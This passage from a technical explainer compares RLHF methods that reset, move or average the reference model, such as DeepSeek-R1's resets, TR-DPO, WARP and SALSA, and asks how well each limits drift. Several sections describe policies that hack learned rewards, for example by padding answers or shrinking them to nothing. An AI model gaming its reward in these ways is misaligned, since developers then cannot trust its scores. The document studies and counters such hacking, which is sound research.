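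Total KL divergence can grow much faster than the number of rounds. Under the same approximation, ten equal rounds in one direction move the model ten times as far as one round, which gives 100 times the KL divergence. Ten equal rounds in unrelated directions would give only ten times the KL divergence of one round. These figures are rough because the approximation fails for large movements, but they show that the total can be large even when the KL divergence in each round is small.

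Exploits can build up over the rounds too. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the best policy at β = 1 used the exploit 3.5% of the time. If the developers made that policy the new reference and trained to the optimum again, the share would rise to 51%, just as if they had halved β.

### DeepSeek-R1: a new reference every 400 steps

DeepSeek used reference resets to train its reasoning models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO for 10,400 steps on problems with checkable answers. It replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps and used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) throughout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

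DeepSeek says it updates the reference model to balance exploration against stability, because a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps. It doesn't appear to have published a matching run with a fixed reference, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain depended on the resets.

R1-Zero did drift visibly. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's multilingual training data. Moving the reference every 400 steps does little to prevent such gradual drift, because each new reference already mixes languages as much as the policy does. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency slowly deteriorated without this reward and stayed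 stable with it, though coding performance was slightly worse.

DeepSeek limited reward hacking mainly through its choice of rewards. It used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them easy to hack in large-scale training. It did use one for helpfulness in the last stage of R1's training, and the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

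### NVIDIA's prolonged training

NVIDIA uses reference resets in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a long run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. As training progressed, they saw the KL term increasingly dominate the loss, so the policy changed less and less.

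This is surprising, because their β was only 0.0001. At that strength, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats is 0.01 points of reward. The $k_3$ estimator, which they put in the loss as GRPO normally does, may explain it. If the policy samples a token whose probability is 0.9 under the reference but only 0.00001 under the policy, $k_3$ is about 90,000, and the penalty on that token is 9 points. Liu, Diao and colleagues also report sudden spikes in KL divergence, which would fit this explanation. A reset removes such spikes because the two models then agree on every token.

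They tracked scores on a validation set drawn from five benchmarks and reset when the scores fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. Each "hard reset" replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reinitialised the optimiser, AdamW, which is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. This erased AdamW's running averages of past gradients and their squares.

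Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. By the end of the first run, training was unstable and validation scores were falling. After a hard reset, the second run continued with the same settings and the scores improved again. In later runs, the team also added the instruction-following data, penalised responses that failed to end properly, sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, and finally doubled the context window to 16,000 tokens.

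The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding, 25.1% on science questions, 18.1% on instruction-following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from learning the right answer format rather than from better reasoning. The starting model had often failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong format, and the team notes that the right one was easy to learn.

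The experiment that comes closest to isolating the resets compares the second run with a continuation of the first. The continued run's performance on Codeforces problems dropped suddenly, and the hard reset restored it. But the reset changed the reference and the optimiser together. After an unstable period, the optimiser's averages can cause bad updates, so erasing them might have been enough. If the new run also started from a snapshot taken before the drop, part of the recovery came from resetting the policy. Separate runs that reset only the reference and only the optimiser would distinguish their effects.

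Removing the penalty would also have stopped it from dominating the loss, and several other teams have removed it. Liu, Diao and colleagues kept it because it preserved variety in the policy's outputs. In their tests without a KL penalty, the entropy of those outputs collapsed early in training, and even the tiny penalty slowed the collapse. They suggest that removing the penalty suits base models that haven't been fine-tuned, whereas their own starting model could already reason coherently.

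NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that a second version of ProRL, again with periodic resets, trained a model for more than 3,000 steps and that the model set a new record for reasoning models of its size. After thousands of steps, however, the gains shrank, and performance then stagnated or began to fall, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. Resets may have delayed the plateau but did not prevent it, and the company's next method samples more responses instead.

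Other researchers move the reference forward to limit how quickly the policy changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that shrinks with every token of reasoning, to encourage shorter answers. A policy that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The researchers therefore penalise divergence from a reference that they refresh at regular intervals. This works like a trust region, a zone around the current model within which updates are considered safe. It prevents a single large change, but many small changes could still erode the policy's ability to reason.

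### Moving the reference in preference training

DPO also relies on a reference model. It trains the policy to prefer the better response in each pair more strongly than the reference does. Let $G$ be the amount by which the policy has widened the gap in log-probability between the two responses, compared with the reference. The strength of the next push on that pair is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta G}}$$

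At the start, $G$ is zero and the fraction is β/2. With β = 0.05, the push falls to less than a tenth of its initial strength once the gap has widened by 60 nats. Replacing the reference resets $G$ to zero and restores the full push.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, argue that this restoration reduces overoptimisation. During DPO training, the probabilities of both the better and the worse response usually fall, so probability must move to responses that appear nowhere in the data. As the pushes weaken, the loss becomes flatter, and the researchers suspect that training then can't easily reverse this movement. Their method, TR-DPO (the letters stand for "trust region"), updates the reference in one of two ways:

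- A soft update blends the weights after every training step: $\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow m\,\theta+(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$.
- A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps: $\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\theta$.

In a toy problem where the probability of every response could be tracked, ordinary DPO moved probability to responses outside the training data. Both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those responses and raised the probability of the preferred ones, on average over 100 runs.

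The soft update restrains the policy very weakly at the chosen settings. With $m=0.6$ and a policy that moves at a steady speed, the reference is less than one training step behind the policy just after each update. $G$ therefore stays close to zero, and DPO keeps pushing every pair at almost full strength. If such a run avoids overoptimisation, the reference is probably not the reason, and the limited length of training may matter more.

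The researchers applied the same updates to IPO and KTO, which are similar to DPO but use different loss functions, and tested all three methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed competing model. The win rates are adjusted for response length because judge models tend to pick long answers.

| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates ($m=0.8$) | Hard updates ($\tau=32$) |
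|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3 Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

A moving reference gave a higher score in every row, though the scores for the fixed reference come from an earlier study whose set-up the team reproduced. The older Pythia models gave less consistent results in direct comparisons on dialogue. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, soft updates beat ordinary DPO in 42.4% of comparisons and lost in 32.4%. For the model with 6.9 billion, they won 35.0% and lost 40.6%.

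Gorbatovski and colleagues tested for overoptimisation separately by varying β. They computed each policy's KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model, which is the right measure of total drift. GPT-4 rated the policies' answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small divergences, fixed and moving references did about equally well. At larger ones, quality began to fall with a fixed reference but kept improving for longer with a moving one and reached a higher peak.

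The researchers conclude that lowering β alone would not achieve the same result. Policies at the same distance from the starting model also differed in quality depending on how they were trained, so distance is a poor guide to quality in this setting. Both conclusions rest on one small model and on GPT-4's judgements on a small set of prompts, and the researchers question whether such automatic ratings are suitable for assessing alignment methods.

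### A reference that moves continuously

Zhang and Ba use a running average of the policy's weights as the reference:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

Elastic Reset keeps the same kind of average but copies it into the policy, which pulls the policy back. Here the policy is not reset, and the reference gradually moves toward it. The average replaces the usual reference in memory, so it needs no extra storage.

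Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with one update every ten training steps, so the reference moves slowly. The starting model makes up 61% of the average after 500 steps and about 5% after 3,000. In a short run, this method is therefore much closer to a fixed reference than TR-DPO's soft updates are.

A reference that follows the policy could in principle make training unstable, so Zhang and Ba worked out when this happens. Let $\delta_t$ be the lag, the distance between the policy and its running average along one direction in weight space. If the average is updated at every step and the reward gradient $g$ stays roughly constant, the lag follows

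$$\delta_{t+1}=(\eta-\alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t+\alpha g$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is again the sensitivity of the outputs in that direction. Each step multiplies the existing lag by $\eta-\alpha\beta\lambda$. The lag stays under control as long as this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. It can never exceed 1, so the condition is

$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$$

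where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. With η = 0.99, a value of 0.5 for $\alpha\beta\lambda$ gives a multiplier of 0.49, and any disturbance dies out smoothly. At 1.5 the multiplier is −0.51, so the policy overshoots the reference and swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. At 2.5 it is −1.51, and every correction overshoots by half as much again as the one before.

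The condition probably matters little at the settings in their experiments. With a learning rate of one millionth and β = 0.001, $\lambda_{\max}$ would have to reach about two billion before training became unstable. This figure is only a rough guide, because the analysis assumes plain gradient steps, but they trained with a version of the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradients.

A stable lag does not keep the policy near its starting point. The same equations imply that the lag settles at a constant value and that the policy then keeps moving at a fraction

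$$\frac{1-\eta}{(1-\eta)+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

of the speed it would have without a penalty. With η = 0.99 and $\alpha\beta\lambda=0.01$, it moves at half speed for as long as the reward keeps pushing. With a fixed reference, η is 1, the fraction is zero and the policy eventually stops. The penalty slows movement most in the directions where the outputs are most sensitive.

### How much did the moving average contribute?

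Zhang and Ba's full method, EMA-PG, combines the moving average with their top-*k* KL estimator, which is exact only for the most probable tokens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% |
| WARP, in Zhang and Ba's version | 10.6% |
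| GRPO with a fixed reference | 31.2% |
| GRPO with the moving average as reference | 34.8% |
| Moving average and top-*k* reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Moving average and top-*k* reverse KL, with an extra term for variety | 42.5% |
| Moving average and top-*k* forward KL | 42.3% |

The moving average accounts for 3.6 points of the 11.1-point gain over GRPO, or about a third. A more precise estimate of the usual penalty, the reverse KL, added only 1.6 points. The larger gains came from either adding a term that moves probability from the most probable tokens to the rest or switching to the forward KL. The added term directly encourages variety, and the forward KL kept the policy's outputs more varied than the reverse KL did for most of training, so variety seems to have mattered more here than the precision of the estimate. The forward KL run also used half the usual learning rate, which could have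 affected its score.

WARP normally includes several stages of merging separately trained models. Zhang and Ba describe their version only as a moving-average reference with a sequence-level KL penalty, so its score of 10.6% is not a fair measure of WARP as a whole. The score is better evidence for their preference for token-level penalties, because the run that scored 34.8% also used a moving-average reference.

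Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 maths problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO and 52.8% after EMA-PG, and they credit the moving average for the improvement over GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose. This is evidence that the policy did more than become more consistent on problems it could already solve, which is a common result of training on reasoning tasks.

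These figures all measure task accuracy. They show that a moving reference can help a policy learn more from reliable rewards, but they don't show how it affects a policy that can exploit its reward.

### Keeping part of the original reference

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose a compromise that penalises distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ and from the current policy $\pi_t$ at the same time. In ordinary PPO, a KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model while a separate limit keeps each update near the current policy. As the two models move apart, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. The researchers instead combine the two restraints in one objective:

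$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\beta\Big(s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which a response's reward beats the average for its prompt, and $s$ is the share of the penalty that refers to the starting model. The two penalties are equivalent to a single one with a blended reference, proportional to $\pi_0^{\,s}\,\pi_t^{\,1-s}$. The best policy for the next round is then

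$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{s}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-s}\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $s=1$, the reference is fixed. With $s=0$, it moves all the way to the current policy in every round, and the policy can drift without limit. Any value in between keeps the total drift bounded. If every round reached its optimum and the scale of the rewards stayed the same, the policy would settle at the same point as under an ordinary KL penalty of strength $s\beta$, so $s=0.1$ would eventually have the same effect as an ordinary penalty a tenth as strong.

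Their algorithm, DAR (dual-regularised advantage regression), turns this formula into a form of supervised fine-tuning. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the software trains the policy to imitate them with the weights

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{s}e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

Responses with high rewards get more weight, and responses that have become much more probable than they were under the starting model get less. Capping the weights keeps a few extreme responses from dominating an update.

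In the main experiments, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model provided the rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's. DAR won 92.4% of these comparisons on average over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. About 70% of that gap came from one summarisation task, and the two methods were nearly equal on harmlessness. DAR also differs from GRPO in its whole training procedure, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reference model.

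A version of PPO with both penalties is a better test of the blended reference. On the helpfulness task, it beat the starting model 90.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. The judge here was the same Qwen model that provided the rewards in the main experiments, so part of the improvement could reflect that model's biases.

He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward than GRPO and PPO at each level of KL divergence. But for DAR they plot the blended divergence, which can be much smaller than the distance from the starting model. With $s=0.1$, a policy that is 50 nats from the starting model and 1 nat from the current policy has a blended divergence of only 5.9 nats. The curves show how much reward DAR earns at each level of blended divergence, but not whether it earns more than GRPO and PPO at the same distance from the starting model.

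The result most relevant to reward hacking comes from varying $s$ on the helpfulness task. As $s$ fell, both measured performance and response length rose. At $s=0$, with no penalty for distance from the starting model, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end of a response. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, and a fully moving reference did not prevent it when the reward came from a learned judge.

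In a separate experiment with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR increased the average response length by 1%, while GRPO increased it by 16%. DAR also scored slightly higher, 8.54 against 8.43 out of 10, on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the answers. Longer answers are a common way to exploit a reward model, so the small increase in length is a sign that DAR's gain did not come from length alone.

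## What does averaging weights do to reward and drift?

Averaging a trained policy's weights with those of its starting model usually reduces drift more than it reduces reward. Developers can do this after training, so they can try many compromises between the two from a single run. Averaging several separately trained policies also helps, because it weakens the changes that differ between runs and keeps the ones they share.

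There is fairly good evidence that averaging weights reduces drift and loss of abilities, but much weaker evidence that it reduces reward hacking, because the main experiments score policies mostly with the reward model used in training.

### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks often produces a useless network. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same function with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging mixes units that compute unrelated things.

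Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model usually avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the units keep their roles. The copies often lie in one connected region of low loss, so the networks on the straight line between them also work well. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. They have observed it in trained networks, but no theorem guarantees it. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues showed in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that copies stay connected even when each one trains on a different reward. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) reports a similar connection between an instruction-following model and one that reasons at length, with the depth of reasoning changing smoothly along the line between them.

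A simple approximation shows why moving part of the way back should be cheap. Suppose the reward gain is proportional to the change in weights, while KL divergence grows with its square, as it does for small movements. If the averaged model keeps a fraction $\eta$ of the change, then

$$\text{reward gain}\approx\eta\,G,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\eta^2 K$$

where $G$ and $K$ are the values for the fully trained policy. Going halfway back would keep half the reward gain and only a quarter of the KL divergence. Real policies move too far for this to be exact. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, found that KL divergence rose almost in proportion to $\eta$, while reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Going partway back was still a good bargain, but for a different reason.

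Averaging doesn't always offer a good compromise. *CFA* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on a navigation task with reinforcement learning and averaged it with the base model at nine ratios. It reports that any shift towards the base model gave up some of the new skill. The paper was promoting a rival method, but the result is a useful warning for skills that depend on large, coordinated changes. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) notes that models trained by reinforcement learning merge better than supervised ones, but a merged model can still do worse than the specialists it combines.

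### Moving a finished model back towards its start

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested the simplest version:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\theta$ is the model after it. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. In the main experiments, the model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, learned from the one with the highest reward, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. It improved at common-sense question answering at first, then got worse.

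The researchers compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank updates, imitation of the starting model's outputs, and a moving-average method they credit to Noukhovitch and colleagues. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly all of these methods across a range of settings.

In a separate test with PPO, averaging weights also clearly beat KL penalties with β between 0.05 and 0.2. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting but sacrificed more reward. PPO collapsed when β was below 0.05, which prevented a proper test of weaker penalties.

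Averaging also compared well with replay, which mixes pretraining data into the later training. Replay used up to four times as much pretraining data as alignment data, and it did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that even this much data covers too little of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining set to protect every ability.

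Developers can choose the compromise between reward and drift after training if they average weights, but they have to choose it before training if they use a penalty. Trying ten values of β takes ten training runs, while trying ten values of α takes one run and ten evaluations. Developers can therefore choose α using human ratings or other tests that are too slow to use during training. However, averaging can only produce models on the line between the two sets of weights being averaged, and a run with a different β might have found a better policy elsewhere.

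Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. Under their formula, this would keep only a fifth of the change from RLHF, which is hard to reconcile with unchanged alignment. The 0.2 may instead be the starting model's share, so it would be safer to test both readings before using the setting.

### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues also divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the retained abilities. The same happened with models trained by DPO and PPO.

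They attribute this to early layers representing basic features of words, which are useful for every task. In their simplified mathematical model, each network relies on a set of features that sometimes fail. If two networks use different features for similar tasks, their average can draw on both sets, which are less likely to fail together. If they use the same features, or if the tasks have nothing in common, averaging doesn't help in this way. The model fits the experiment, but it describes a simple classifier rather than a language model.

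The team then optimized a separate ratio for each block, holding the mean ratio fixed, to make the trained policy's own high-reward responses as probable as possible. This improved on uniform averaging, though six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three. With more ratios to adjust, reward rose but reading comprehension fell, which suggests overfitting to the reward.

The next table gives results for two public 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged the win rate.

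| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged by block | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged by block | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The win rates suggest that averaging didn't make the answers worse, but GPT-4 is not an independent judge here, because these models were trained on preference data that relied largely on its ratings.

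*GRIP* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to set the ratios for averaging the weights of a reasoning model and a model that answers directly. Answers are rewarded for being correct and short. The original weights stay frozen and only the ratios change, so training can produce only blends of the two models. The researchers therefore left out the KL penalty.

### How WARP combines three kinds of averaging

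Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) to improve the whole trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Each round has three stages.

1. **Train against a moving reference.** Several copies of the starting model train separately. Each has a KL penalty that measures distance from a running average of its own weights, as in Zhang and Ba's later method. The average moves 1% of the way to the policy at every step.
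2. **Merge the policies.** Spherical interpolation combines the separate copies into one model.
3. **Move back.** A linear average of the merged model and the round's starting model, $(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$, gives the result. With the usual setting of η = 0.3, it keeps 30% of the change and becomes the starting model for the next round.

The first stage permits drift and the third reduces it. The first round lasts 9,000 steps, but after 500 steps the original model makes up less than 1% of the moving reference, so for most of the round almost nothing pulls the policy back to where it began.

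For two policies, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be their changes from the starting model and $\Omega$ the angle between those changes. Spherical interpolation gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{init}}+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

where $\lambda$ is the second policy's share, normally one half. If the two changes have the same length, the merged change has that length too. A linear average is shorter, by a factor of

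$$\sqrt{1-2(1-\cos\Omega)(\lambda-\lambda^2)}$$

Ramé and colleagues found that the weight changes from different training runs were almost perpendicular, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. The linear average of two of these changes has 71% of their length, and the average of five has 45%. Linear merging therefore also moves the model back towards its starting weights.

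This geometry suggests why merging helps. Suppose that each policy's change contains a small useful part common to both and a much larger part peculiar to its own run. Under the earlier approximation, merging two equally good policies should have the following effects:

| Model | Share of each change kept | Reward gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy alone | 100% of one | 1 | 1 |
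| Linear average | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spherical interpolation | 71% | 1.41 | 1 |

The experiments followed this pattern roughly. Linear averaging mainly reduced KL divergence, while spherical interpolation raised reward at a slightly higher KL divergence.

### What each stage of WARP contributed

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Google's Gemma 7B. With a fixed reference, reward soon levelled off at about −0.62 when β was 0.1, and at about −0.46 when β was 0.01. Without a penalty, KL divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps, and the team stopped the run. A run with a moving reference and β = 0.1 matched the reward of the β = 0.01 run at low KL divergence, then reached higher rewards.

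Moving the merged policy back towards its starting point gave a higher reward at each level of KL divergence than the training runs had reached. Merging more policies, up to the maximum of five, improved the results further. Moving back a single, unmerged policy gave a much smaller gain. Averaging four checkpoints from the same run before moving back didn't help, so the benefit depends on merging separate runs.

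Longer training also improved results at low KL divergence, as long as the researchers then moved the weights further back toward the initial model. With a KL penalty alone, developers who want low drift have to restrain the policy from the start.

Each of five rounds of the procedure raised the reward–KL curve, but by less each time. People or programs may rate answers differently from the reward model, so the team also compared answers side by side with those of rival models. In the next table, positive scores favour the model in the first column, and a slight preference counts as 0.5 points.

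| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| First stage of WARP only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving reference alone did no better than the existing release, so the lead over it came from merging and moving back.

The three-round model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six reported benchmarks. The largest gain was on the school maths problems of GSM8K, from 55.6% to 66.8%, and the smallest was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56.4% to 57.6%. On the programming test HumanEval, it scored 50.0%, compared with 46.9% for Gemma 7B 1.1. These comparisons provide little evidence about forgetting because they leave out the model WARP started from, and Gemma 7B 1.1 came from a different training process.

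WARP used about five times as many training steps as a single run. Its three rounds, with two policies per round, took 46,000 steps in total, compared with 9,000 for the single run. The policies within a round can train at the same time, but each round has to wait for the previous one. Some of WARP's advantage over single runs could come from the extra computation. The finished model takes no more computation to run than any other model of its size.

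### An averaged model as the reference

Averaging can also improve the reference model, from which a KL penalty measures distance. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds. They then trained one copy with PPO, using the average of the two as the reference. Even before reinforcement learning, the average earned a higher mean reward than either copy.

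SALSA was tested on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With ties counted as half a win, it won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons with ordinary PPO across three sets of prompts. Most comparisons were ties. On one set of 160 prompts, for example, the Llama model trained with SALSA won 29, lost 21 and tied 110. If ties are ignored, five of SALSA's nine leads are larger than chance would usually produce.

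The benefit came from averaging the weights rather than just having a second model. When Chegini and colleagues penalised the policy's distance from each copy separately, the policy won only 47% to 48% of comparisons with PPO. Adding more copies to the average raised the win rate.

SALSA worked best with β = 0.01, while PPO with the ordinary reference needed β = 0.2 and produced gibberish at 0.01. The averaged reference thus allowed a penalty one twentieth as strong, so the policy could move further from that reference. SALSA is therefore a way to gain reward rather than to limit drift. The researchers didn't test for lost abilities.

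With a strong penalty, SALSA's responses shrank towards zero length, a failure that Chegini and colleagues call the "KL-Hack". An empty response has no KL divergence from any reference. Shortening responses reduces the penalty from the first step because the policy starts at some distance from the averaged reference. If the two differed by 0.05 nats per token, the penalty at β = 0.2 would be 4 points for a 400-token answer and zero for an empty one. An ordinary reference is identical to the policy at the start, so the penalty is initially zero for answers of any length.

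### Use in released models

According to the overview *Model Merging* (2026), developers often merge a fine-tuned model with its base model to recover general skills, but researchers have studied this less systematically than other kinds of merging. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025) lists an improved version of WARP among its reinforcement learning methods. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes averaging models trained with different data or settings at each stage after pretraining, including DPO. Neither report appears to isolate how much the averaging contributed.

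*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) used weight averaging to counter forgetting in a small model for long research tasks. Fine-tuning on the target tasks had weakened the model's understanding of long contexts and complex instructions, so the developers merged the fine-tuned model with its base. They did this after supervised training, so it isn't evidence about drift from reinforcement learning.

Merging can also happen repeatedly during training. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a method for supervised fine-tuning in which the distance between the models, rather than a fixed schedule, determines when to merge them. A similar rule might help time policy resets, which Noukhovitch and colleagues scheduled by hand.

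### Does averaging reduce reward hacking?

In theory, moving a policy's weights back towards their starting values can undo hacking. In the earlier example with three responses, the best policy at β = 0.5 used the exploit 51% of the time. If log-probabilities change in proportion to the weights, moving the weights halfway back gives the best policy at β = 1, which uses the exploit only 3.5% of the time. This works because the starting model almost never used the exploit.

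Merging separately trained policies offers less protection. It weakens quirks learned in only one run, but policies trained on the same reward model tend to learn to exploit the same weaknesses, and merging normally preserves an exploit that all of them share.

WARP's results contain some signs of reward hacking. Responses grew longer as KL divergence rose, which Ramé and colleagues regard as a form of reward hacking. At the same KL divergence, the third round's responses were longer than the first's, so repeated merging hadn't removed the exploit, and it couldn't be detected from KL divergence alone. The reward–KL curve also kept improving in the fourth and fifth rounds, while the side-by-side scores stopped rising after the third. Ramé and colleagues had no gold reward model to test for reward hacking, because they had used the largest available reward model for training.

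They reduced the length problem by merging two policies, one trained with a small length penalty and one without. The responses became shorter and the reward–KL curve improved. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages several reward models, which addresses errors in the reward before any policy can exploit them.

*Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025) makes a more direct claim. It reports that averaging a pretrained model and a fine-tuned reasoning model in equal parts before reinforcement learning made training more stable and less prone to reward hacking. A blend with 90% of the fine-tuned model earned more reward on long responses, but reward alone can't show which blend hacked less.

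The clearest effect on hacking comes from moving past a trained model rather than back towards the start. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained two coding models, one with a strict reward and one with a looser reward that led to inefficient programs and more failures from exceeding resource limits. They treated the difference between the two sets of weights as the direction of the hack and moved the strict model further away from it:

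$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{strict}}+\gamma\,(\theta_{\text{strict}}-\theta_{\text{loose}})$$

A positive $\gamma$ suppressed the behaviour more than strict training had, in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and in tasks that included tool use. Averaging the two models only produced behaviour in between. The extrapolated models stayed on the same trade-off between correctness and efficiency, so a gain in one came with a loss in the other. The method also requires a reward strict enough to discourage the exploit, which developers can write only if they already know the exploit.

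## Is moving the reference the same as using a weaker penalty?

In theory, the two are the same if training reaches the optimum before every reference reset. In that case, $k$ rounds at penalty strength β end at the same policy as one round at β/k with a fixed reference, so moving the reference gives no extra protection against reward hacking.

In summarisation experiments with a gold reward model, however, reference resets produced clearly more gold reward than any weaker penalty the researchers tried. The researchers think this is because resets lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but the theory behind it rests on assumptions that don't fit language models well.

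### Why *k* rounds equal one round at β/k

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. If the reference is the optimum from the previous round, the multiplications accumulate:

$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{k-2}\,e^{2r/\beta}\;\propto\;\dots\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ rounds. Since $kr/\beta$ equals $r/(\beta/k)$, $\pi_k$ is the optimum for a penalty of strength $\beta/k$ that measures distance from the starting model.

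Ackermann and colleagues give the same derivation but call the starting model policy 1, so their policy $k$ comes after only $k-1$ completed rounds. Counting completed rounds is safer than going by the policy number.

The next table applies this to the earlier example with three possible responses, using β = 1 in every round.

| Completed rounds | Equivalent β | Exploit | Expected true reward | KL from the round's own reference (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) |
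|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1% | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5% | 1.48 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 0.87 | 1.08 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 96.0% | 0.08 | 0.52 | 6.50 |

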